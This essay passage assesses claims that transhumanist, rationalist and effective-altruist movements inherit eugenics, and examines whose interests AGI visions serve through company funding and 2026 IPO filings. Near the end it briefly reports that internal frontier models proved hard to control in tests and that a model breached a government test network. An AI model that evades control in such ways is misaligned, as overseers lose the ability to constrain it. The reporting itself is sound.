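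Some believers have been much more willing to revise their views. Yudkowsky gave up both his date of 2021 and his confidence that superintelligence would be good for people, though he still expects an intelligence explosion. Patel moved his forecast forward and cited the results in mathematics, so others can judge whether that reason is good. Sceptics should be held to the same standard. Anyone who said that deep learning had hit a wall, saw it keep improving, and now predicts another wall with equal confidence is also treating a forecast as an article of faith.

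## Whether these movements inherit eugenics

Some critics trace these movements to eugenics, a more damaging origin than Christianity. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from beliefs "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Other researchers have adopted their account. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, relies on it to explain the origins of the AI safety movement.

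In the transcript of Truthdig's 2023 event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalls that she wanted to write about eugenics in the AGI movement. She and Torres kept having to explain that the same person belonged to several overlapping groups, so they gave the groups one name, TESCREAL. Torres knew the groups firsthand, having been a longtermist for years.

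### Seven movements and two waves

Gebru and Torres connect each of the seven movements to eugenics or to attitudes they associate with it. The table follows Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains their paper for general readers.

| Movement | Central belief | Alleged link |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed their biological limits | Julian Huxley, a eugenicist, popularised the word |
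| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform history | Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to build "transhuman AGI" |
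| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | Members dwell on IQ and cite the political scientist Charles Murray |
| Effective altruism | People should calculate how to do the most good | One organisation tested a score for people that included IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters most | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

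These links are of very different kinds, and the last has nothing to do with heredity.

Eugenics began with the English scientist Francis Galton, who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that several generations of well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and those they considered unfit to have fewer or none. California began sterilising people by force in 1909 and continued until 1979. Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

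Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second wave followed the development of genetic engineering in the 1970s, which made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the waves differed mainly in method, since first-wave eugenicists tried to change who had children, while their successors would change genes or bodies directly. By this definition, transhumanism is a form of eugenics even without coercion. For many people, though, coercion is what made eugenics monstrous, and much of the dispute is about whether the word still fits without it.

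Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) reports that the paper gives four reasons for treating the movements as one: they share ancestors and members, they expect either utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes are common among them, and very rich people support them. Only the first and third reasons bear on eugenics.

Gebru and Torres then extend their argument from the bundle to AI. Goertzel co-edited the first book on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2007, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term. Gebru says that reading Goertzel convinced her of a direct link, because he wanted to create successors to humanity. She and Torres argue that AGI would be the superior being that eugenicists had hoped to breed. They accept that many AI researchers don't hold these beliefs, and claim only that the beliefs drive the race to build AGI.

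They blame the race for four kinds of harm:

- Engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense.
- Very large models use a great deal of energy, and their builders often don't know what is in the training data.
- Companies that describe a machine as thinking or conscious draw attention away from their own conduct, such as paying Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.
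- Talk of human extinction lets the same companies present themselves as humanity's protectors.

Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work instead on defined tasks they can write safety tests for, such as detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language.

### What Huxley passed on

Huxley's career is the best evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics. He was vice-president of the British Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. Globaia wrongly dates his development of transhumanism to his presidency; he was using the word by 1951. But he was already a committed eugenicist by then. In a 1936 lecture he suggested that unemployed men on relief should have to stop having children, and that a few months in a labour camp might deter those who didn't. By 1962 he was recommending that couples voluntarily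 use sperm from outstanding donors.

Most of his 1957 essay is about other things, such as his wish for handsome towns, a richer inner life and an end to the belief that misery is inevitable. His call for "quality of people, not mere quantity" is the one phrase that sounds eugenic, but the policy he draws from it is to slow world population growth.

Transhumanism got its name from Huxley, a eugenicist, but that doesn't by itself show that it got its programme from him. The movement's hopes for cryonics, nanotechnology and uploading came from other people. Today's transhumanists do share Huxley's doctrine that humanity should take charge of its own evolution. That doctrine could lead to different conclusions, since Haldane held it too and argued against compulsory sterilisation in *Heredity and Politics* (1938).

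Proving that these movements descend from eugenics would settle little by itself. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, which medical researchers use every day without inheriting his views on race. Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025) links eugenicists' techniques of data collection and prediction to today's "big data" regimes, according to Data & Society, which hosted Chan with Gebru and Torres. The comparison could be useful if it shows that people are using similar techniques to sort and control the same groups, but the techniques' origin alone is not enough to support it.

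*Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to their own views, tracing their complaints about techno-utopianism to theological and political disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If an embarrassing or narrow ancestry discredited an idea, few ideas on either side would survive. The theologian Oliver Dürr, in *Transhumanism*, also finds eugenics in the movement's history, but he, like Gebru and Torres, has to say what today's movements inherited from eugenics and why it is wrong.

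### The same people

The evidence that these movements shared members is much stronger. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky was an Extropian in the 1990s before he started his institute and *LessWrong*. The movements also shared funders, some of whom, including Thiel, later put money into AI companies. The founders of these movements clearly formed a social network, as Gebru and Torres said.

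It is harder to say what this shows about everyone else. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and objects that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. The writer R. U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, describes Torres's bundle as a claim that these movements form a single force that many of the richest people in technology have embraced. It remains unclear how many people hold all seven views.

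A survey could help show whether the seven views form a single movement. Researchers could ask effective altruists, rationalists and employees of AI companies about each view separately, without using the acronym. If most people who accept one view accept five or six, Torres would be right to speak of a single movement. If only a few dozen well-known people do, the acronym describes a network of leaders. Cosmism would probably get the least support, since few people in Silicon Valley call themselves cosmists.

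### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote to the Extropian mailing list praising blunt speech. His example was the sentence that black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He denied disliking black people, but said most listeners would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, which he illustrated with a racial slur.

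He published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. In his apology he called it disgusting and repudiated it. He also called it deeply unfair that unequal access to schooling, food and health care could lead to differences in ability. But he took no position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise and he would leave it to others. He denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured giving parents wide choice about genetic screening.

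The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Torres understandably thought the apology inadequate, since Bostrom repudiated the message without saying that its central claim was false. Oxford University investigated and, by Bostrom's account, concluded later that year that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

The email shows that one of transhumanism's most important figures once held a belief about race that many first-wave eugenicists also held, and felt able to share it with the list. Globaia says that other leading members also ranked races by intelligence there, which makes the email harder to dismiss as one student's lapse. Globaia also says that members worried the press would call them neo-eugenicists, but this is weaker evidence, because people fear false accusations as well as true ones. The email does not propose controlling who has children, and Bostrom's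 later arguments about machine intelligence do not depend on what it says.

### Intelligence and embryos

Gebru and Torres also object to the movements' preoccupation with intelligence. *Whose Safety?* adds that the bundle relies on the first wave's ideas about IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric that would have deducted points from candidates with a normal IQ of 100. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between races.

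Bostrom's discussion of "dysgenic pressures" is weaker evidence of a eugenic inheritance than it looks. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, he treated as a possible danger the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people have more children and will gradually make the species less intelligent. But he added that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first.

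The idea of superintelligence doesn't depend on IQ either. An IQ test ranks people against one another, while Chalmers's argument requires only that machines become able to design better machines. The link to eugenics here rests on the shared word "intelligence".

The doctrine overlaps much more closely in embryo selection. Couples having IVF often produce several embryos, and a laboratory can read each one's DNA and estimate traits from it. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo, compared with an average one, is roughly:

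G = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the embryos' genetic potential, m is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the average, and r is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom took s to be 7.5 IQ points. With ten embryos, m is about 1.54, so perfect prediction (r = 1) would give a gain of 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. With a hundred embryos, m rises only to about 2.5 and the gain to about 19 points.

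Real predictions are far from perfect. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the start-up Heliospect Genomics claimed a gain of more than six points and was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began selling embryo tests that include predicted intelligence.

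Thiel's investment firm backed Nucleus, and Altman invested in an earlier embryo-selection company, Genomic Prediction. Gwern's website lists a long 2016 essay on embryo selection for intelligence under its "transhumanism" tag. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who has worked for Herasight, published a paper titled "Defending eugenics" in 2018. These companies and their defenders share Galton's aim of raising intelligence by influencing who is born, and Anomaly accepts the word "eugenics" for it.

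The connection with AGI is weaker. A child selected as an embryo today won't be an adult for about twenty years, so people who expect superintelligence within ten have little reason to care about gaining a few points of IQ. Embryo selection and AGI attract some of the same investors, but one doesn't lead to the other.

### Parents' choices and social pressure

Defenders of enhancement say that the aim of eugenics was not what made it wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Agar used the term "liberal eugenics" for a system in which parents make the decisions and the state promotes no ideal human type. California's officials sterilised people against their will, often because they were poor or disabled, whereas a couple can refuse an embryo test and still have children. That is an enormous moral difference, and Gebru and Torres's distinction between two waves of eugenics, which is based on method,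 doesn't capture it.

But coercion doesn't fully separate the old eugenics from modern enhancement. In the early 1930s the British Eugenics Society campaigned to legalise sterilisation that was supposed to be voluntary, and Huxley's donor scheme would not have forced anyone to take part. Some modern defenders of enhancement also go beyond offering a choice. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents have a moral reason to select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. On that view, parents who decline may seem to be doing something wrong.

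Torres thinks a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. Disability scholars have explained how this could happen. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson describes a "velvet eugenics", in which commerce and ordinary ideas about a good life eliminate certain kinds of people without any law requiring it. Adrienne Asch, who was blind, objected that prenatal tests encourage parents to judge the whole child by one trait.

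Denmark has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome since 2004. Nearly all accept it, and more than 95% of those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. In 2019, only 18 children with the condition were born in the country. No official ordered this result, but it is close to what a government would have achieved by trying to prevent these births.

These figures don't prove pressure, since parents may be choosing what they want. Researchers would have to find out whether doctors give parents balanced information, whether parents who continue the pregnancy get help, and whether support for disabled people shrinks as their numbers fall. If parents lost insurance or services for refusing a test, their choice would be much less voluntary. The objection is serious, but it applies to selecting children whether or not transhumanists do it, including in an ordinary public health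 service with no connection to Silicon Valley.

### Opponents in one family

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a computational neuroscientist, attacked the acronym in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argued that it lumps people who disagree about nearly everything into one sinister elite, and that it leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Bernal and Haldane, who helped create the transhumanist programme, were Marxists, and Hughes's own democratic transhumanism calls for public provision. The pair returned to the subject in a 2025 Bungacast podcast episode, *Are we living in fast times*, which also covered what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would look like.

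The label's critics have a point about politics. It covers both Hughes and Thiel, so you can't infer much from it about a person's views on taxes, public health care or who should own AI. But it is unfair to call Gebru and Torres's argument a conspiracy theory, because they name the organisations and quote public documents, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan.

The deepest disagreement within the bundle is over AGI. Yudkowsky wants to stop its development and has said governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by air strike. Effective accelerationists want it as soon as possible. Torres argues in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the two sides have common origins. In Torres's account, both imagine people becoming digital, living forever and colonising space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill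 everyone first. On this view, their dispute doesn't show that the movements are unrelated.

That answer counters the claim that the groups can't be related, since Catholics and Protestants fought wars over a religion they shared. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, which suggests that the branch that fears AGI helped start the race to build it, which it now wants to end.

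The answer works less well for a claim about what drives the race today. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry defending the framework, Torres says the movement reasons that utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion outright, and so do the many longtermists who want a pause. Torres says the framework reveals the race's root causes, rather than its consequences for society. But the hope of building a machine with general intelligence goes back at least to Alan Turing and the founders of AI in the 1950s, long before the Extropians. Companies also have plainer motives, such as profit and the fear that a rival will get there first. Showing that the ideology matters as much as Torres thinks would require finding decisions that a company with only those motives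 would not have made. The early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI is a good candidate, because few ordinary investors then expected a return, but today's spending is a much weaker one.

### The claims that stand without eugenics

Gebru and Torres's account of a small network of founders and funders doesn't depend on Huxley having joined the Eugenics Society. Neither do their complaints about the treatment of Kenyan workers and carelessly gathered data. Anyone who thinks a system needs a defined purpose before engineers can make it safe can also accept their argument about testing without holding any view about Galton. That argument has become harder to act on, since general systems now do so much that narrow ones can't.

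The claim that these movements have roots in eugenics is partly true. Transhumanism took its name and one of its central ideas from a eugenicist, some of its leading figures have held ugly views about race, and some of its supporters now fund companies that select embryos for intelligence. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, notes that some critics go much further and consider all worries about alignment fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Good's worry about machines that might exterminate us and Christiano's worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals show that this broader claim is false.

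The argument is weakest where it links eugenic ancestry to present harm. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the AGI movement because of its eugenic roots, and that they lead to systems which harm marginalised groups. Gebru's best-known research points to a simpler cause. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Standard collections of faces contained far too few dark-skinned women, and the companies hadn't checked how well their programs worked for them. These failures didn't require anyone to believe in the singularity or eugenics. The programs also had the kind of narrow, defined task that Gebru and Torres recommend, which allowed the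 two researchers to show that they were unfair but hadn't prevented the unfairness.

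## Whose interests the visions serve

The charge that these visions make people rich is easier to check than the charge about eugenics, because companies leave e-mails, contracts and share prospectuses. Becker argues that the visions make great wealth and power look deserved. More cynical critics suspect that the people at the top don't believe what they say. But the leaders may be sincere, and investors may determine which sincere people get to lead by choosing whom to fund.

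### How the ideas reached the companies

Peter Thiel began supporting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute in 2006, when he offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. He eventually gave it more than $1 million. He had no obvious way to profit from a small charity concerned about machines that did not yet exist, but through it he met people who wanted to build them.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. According to *The New York Times* in 2023, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis talked about chess instead of business, Thiel invited them back the next day, and Thiel's firm later invested £1.4 million. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million.

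OpenAI began partly as a reaction to that purchase. In a May 2015 e-mail to Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, with staff paid like those of a successful start-up if it worked. Three months earlier he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog.

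In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao suggests that Altman was echoing Musk's fears to win him over. The e-mail doesn't show whether Altman was sincere, because he might have sent it to a possible donor either way.

Effective altruists became involved soon afterwards. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, promised OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and advisers to the foundation, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

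The Amodeis and five others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing, led its first big funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led the next, of $580 million. Google and Amazon later invested billions. So people in the movements paid for the early, speculative stages of these companies, and ordinary commercial investors took over once there was a product to sell.

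### What a vision can buy

A promise to transform the world helps a company raise money because investors pay for small chances of enormous success. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 2% chance of being worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth $50 billion. Its expected value is then about $250 billion. If a good story persuades the investor that the chance is 10%, the expected value rises to more than $1 trillion, even if the company hasn't gained any customers.

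In 2023 fundraising documents obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That hasn't happened yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of this year. OpenAI made a stranger pitch when it began taking investors' money in 2019, advising them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

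Visions also attract staff. In a 2013 blog post that Hao uses as an epigraph, Altman repeated a saying that the most successful people create religions, and added that the best founders want to build something close to a religion and find that a company is the easiest way to do it. In a 2016 e-mail that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI got closer, although sharing everything was useful for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI's leaders therefore understood that at least some of its idealistic language about openness helped it recruit.

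A mission can also help a company keep its staff. In 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers packages of $100 million or more, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down. They also owned part of a company whose value was rising very fast, so loyalty to the mission wasn't their only reason to stay.

The visions' effect on regulation is harder to determine, because companies have used them to argue for opposite policies. Andreessen says that slowing AI down causes deaths, an argument that suits his interests as an investor who dislikes rules. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he has also accused AI bosses who warn of disaster of wanting rules that would protect them from new competitors. Altman gave some grounds for this suspicion in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* revealed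 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law, partly so that general-purpose systems would not automatically count as high-risk.

Since then, companies have spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation, and in an interview with ABC News this June, Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of unsafe models. Rules might protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, but the government could also block Anthropic's own releases, and the company makes most of its money from having models that are among the most advanced.

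The visions can also give their promoters a say over matters that would otherwise belong to the public. For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI, a term whose meaning philosophers dispute. Microsoft would then lose its rights to newer technology. According to The Information, the two companies agreed in 2023 to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. In 2025 they gave the decision to an independent panel.

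Farrell concludes from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's singularity, and that this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips. If he is right, the idea shaped American foreign policy. The policy didn't serve every AI company equally, since it reduced chipmakers' sales while protecting American AI developers from Chinese competition.

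### How AI safety became a field

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examine how one group gained this kind of authority. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk merged into a single community that produces knowledge about AI safety and recruits people to produce more of it. They look at how it does this through web forums and career advice, forecasts of when AI will arrive, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and government, where they continue to influence how others think about AI.

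Much of this is normal for any new field. Cancer charities also pay for research, train young scientists and lobby governments. Ahmed and her colleagues make a stronger point about who checks the work. If the same few donors pay for the forecasts, the research and the career advice, people who doubt the basic assumptions are less likely to apply for funding or get it.

The prizes show that the community did want criticism, up to a point. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. But the fund planned to measure success mainly by how far its own staff and chosen judges changed their minds. It collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's company two months later.

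### What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors

This year two of the companies had to describe their visions in documents they can be sued over. Maréchal writes that much of SpaceX's pitch depends on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. The opening of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from June, gives a different impression. The glossary has entries for "Kardashev Type II" and for Grok, its AI model, but none for AGI or superintelligence. Instead, SpaceX predicts "an unprecedented expansion in the global economy, leading to an age of abundance". It expects AI in space to draw on "the virtually limitless power of the Sun", and its own work to open trillion-dollar markets on the Moon and Mars. This vision closely fits Becker's account of technological salvation, though it depends more on rockets and solar panels than on a superhuman mind.

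The company's accounts show how much of the price rested on this future. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), SpaceX told investors that its markets could be worth $28.5 trillion, 93% of it from AI. In 2025 its AI business brought in $3.2 billion, 17% of company revenue, and lost $6.4 billion before interest and tax. Its satellite internet business made a profit of $4.4 billion on the same basis. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the sale depended on expected growth and on investors' servility to Musk. Wang (2026) reports that SpaceX had warned in an earlier filing that its space data centres and settlements relied on unproven technologies and might never make money.

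Anthropic was more restrained. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing "advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" and does not mention AGI. The wording has changed little since the 2021 incorporation papers, which referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the cover, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can appoint most of the board. Buyers of the shares would therefore have little control over the future they were paying for.

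In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, Anthropic has made Good's 1965 argument its commercial strategy.

Anthropic also gave investors a long list of dangers in its IPO filing. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures. The company also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe caused by AI, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

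These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and doing so makes them harder to sue. The tone of the warnings is better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If fear were simply good for sales, Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to stress the danger more in its prospectus.

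### Counting what executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure how far AI leaders share an excessive trust in technology. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors and found 32 suitable articles and book chapters by them from 2017 onwards. He then chose two each by the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

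He then labelled the sentences. Twelve labels mark a belief in technology's superiority, such as the idea that it drives all progress, and each has an opposite for sentences that reject the belief. Ten more mark how a writer responds to worries about AI. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave some double weight. For example, if a 2,000-word article has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that overrate efficiency, the rates are three and two. Progress counts double, so these sentences add 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 to the article's total for the doctrine. The final score is that total minus the total against the doctrine.

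| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Texts that combine a near-utopian future with technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress | 10 of 14 |
| Texts that admit a risk and then answer it in a way that favours technology | 13 of 14 |
| Authors whose later text scored higher than their earlier one | 5 of 7 |

Every text except Andreessen's manifesto admitted a risk and then explained it away; the manifesto admitted none. Pérez-Urbina also found that Andreessen's articles were almost entirely one-sided, while a 2023 text by Amodei on safety rules scored heavily against the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina classes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as benign techno-optimism, a group whose writers combine great hopes with political and social remedies.

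The study is good evidence that these leaders don't all write alike, and that they often turn from a danger to a technical solution. It is much weaker evidence of change over time. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would still rise about 23% of the time. Altman's two texts are also from the same year, as are Andreessen's.

A more serious problem with the scoring is that a writer who refutes a criticism earns points for the doctrine, even if the refutation is sound. Pérez-Urbina worked alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have labelled the sentences the same way. He calls the scores rough guides and says they don't measure anyone's beliefs. They can't show whether Altman writes about abundance because he expects it or because investors like it.

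### When alarm is also advertising

Fear can sell a technology, as praise can. In a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. If a social media company boasts that it can control what people buy, and a critic warns that it is destroying free will, both are telling advertisers that the product works. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but others have since applied the idea to AI companies that issue such warnings themselves.

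Critics who see commercial interests behind these visions usually target Anthropic. On 1 June 2026 the company announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later it published an essay on how quickly its AI was learning to improve AI. According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the essay that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and urged the whole industry to pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing".

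The timing looks bad, and the proposal committed Anthropic to little, because it would apply only if competitors around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it. But it was more than publicity, because if governments had adopted it, they would have limited the growth that investors were about to pay for.

A better way to judge an alarming claim is to see whether outsiders can confirm it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it might help people break through security across the internet. That month Mythos became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses for tests. Anthropic's warning described something the model could do, though it may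 also have been good publicity.

### Beliefs that came before the money

Many of these people said the same things when nobody would pay them for it, which is the simplest evidence that their visions are not just salesmanship. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, when most academics found the subject slightly embarrassing. Yudkowsky had been predicting a singularity since he was a teenager. Neither could have known that investors would later spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

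Private messages also suggest that the fear of an AI dictatorship was sincere. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and objected that his plan for the company could make him the dictator. They had little reason to send their biggest donor such a letter as a sales pitch. Musk replied that he would stop giving money until they committed to staying. But Brockman was also thinking about his own wealth. In a diary that came out in the court case, he asked what would get him to $1 billion.

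Hao's book supports this mixed picture. She harshly criticises OpenAI and compares it to a colonial empire, but she doesn't describe its staff as frauds. By her account, Sutskever told colleagues that they would need a bunker before they released AGI, and once burned a wooden figure that represented an AI with the wrong goals. No customers were present, so he probably wasn't trying to impress them.

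Some insiders have risked money or left jobs over their views. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take the shares. The State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned this February with a warning that "the world is in peril". When Coxon left in September, he wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. These statements came weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares and seem unlikely to have helped the sale.

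Anthropic as a company has also accepted a large cost. According to Nolan, it refused to give the US military unrestricted permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A trial court mostly sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal may have impressed some customers and recruits, but a company interested only in money would probably have agreed.

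On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training the models. Companies can't charge customers for a model they keep in the laboratory. That, and the fact that some employees wanted to stop making the product, count against the cynical view that calling a model too dangerous to sell is the best way to advertise it.

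Six days earlier, on the eve of Anthropic's first day of trading, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". In 2023 the center had organised a warning about extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed. The new statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and criticised the company for dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to accelerationists. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's competing company xAI, so a sceptic could suspect a commercial motive here too, but that would not explain why so many people who share Anthropic's fears signed the statement.

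### Three explanations

The evidence can help to decide between cynical sales talk, sincere belief, and sincere belief that money has selected. They predict different things:

| | Cynical sales talk | Sincere belief | Sincere belief selected by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Contradict the public claims | Match them | Match them |
| When the belief began | When it started to pay | Often before | Often before, but believers without funding stay obscure |
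| When the belief becomes expensive | Leaders drop it | Companies keep it | Some people keep it and leave, while companies weaken it |
| The version that spreads | Whatever sells | The one with the best arguments | The one that justifies building AI |

Cynicism might explain some people's views, but it can't account for Legg's thesis, Kokotajlo's shares or the letter to Musk. Altman is the hardest to judge. He has publicly expressed fear of AI, then delight, then fear again, usually in ways that suited his company, but he may have changed his mind as AI changed.

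OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the belief that AI would transform the world, but weakened the promises that could have stopped them from growing. Sincerity alone doesn't explain this. OpenAI began as a nonprofit so that commercial interests wouldn't control AGI, and then took billions from commercial investors. Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and dropped the promise in the year it sold shares.

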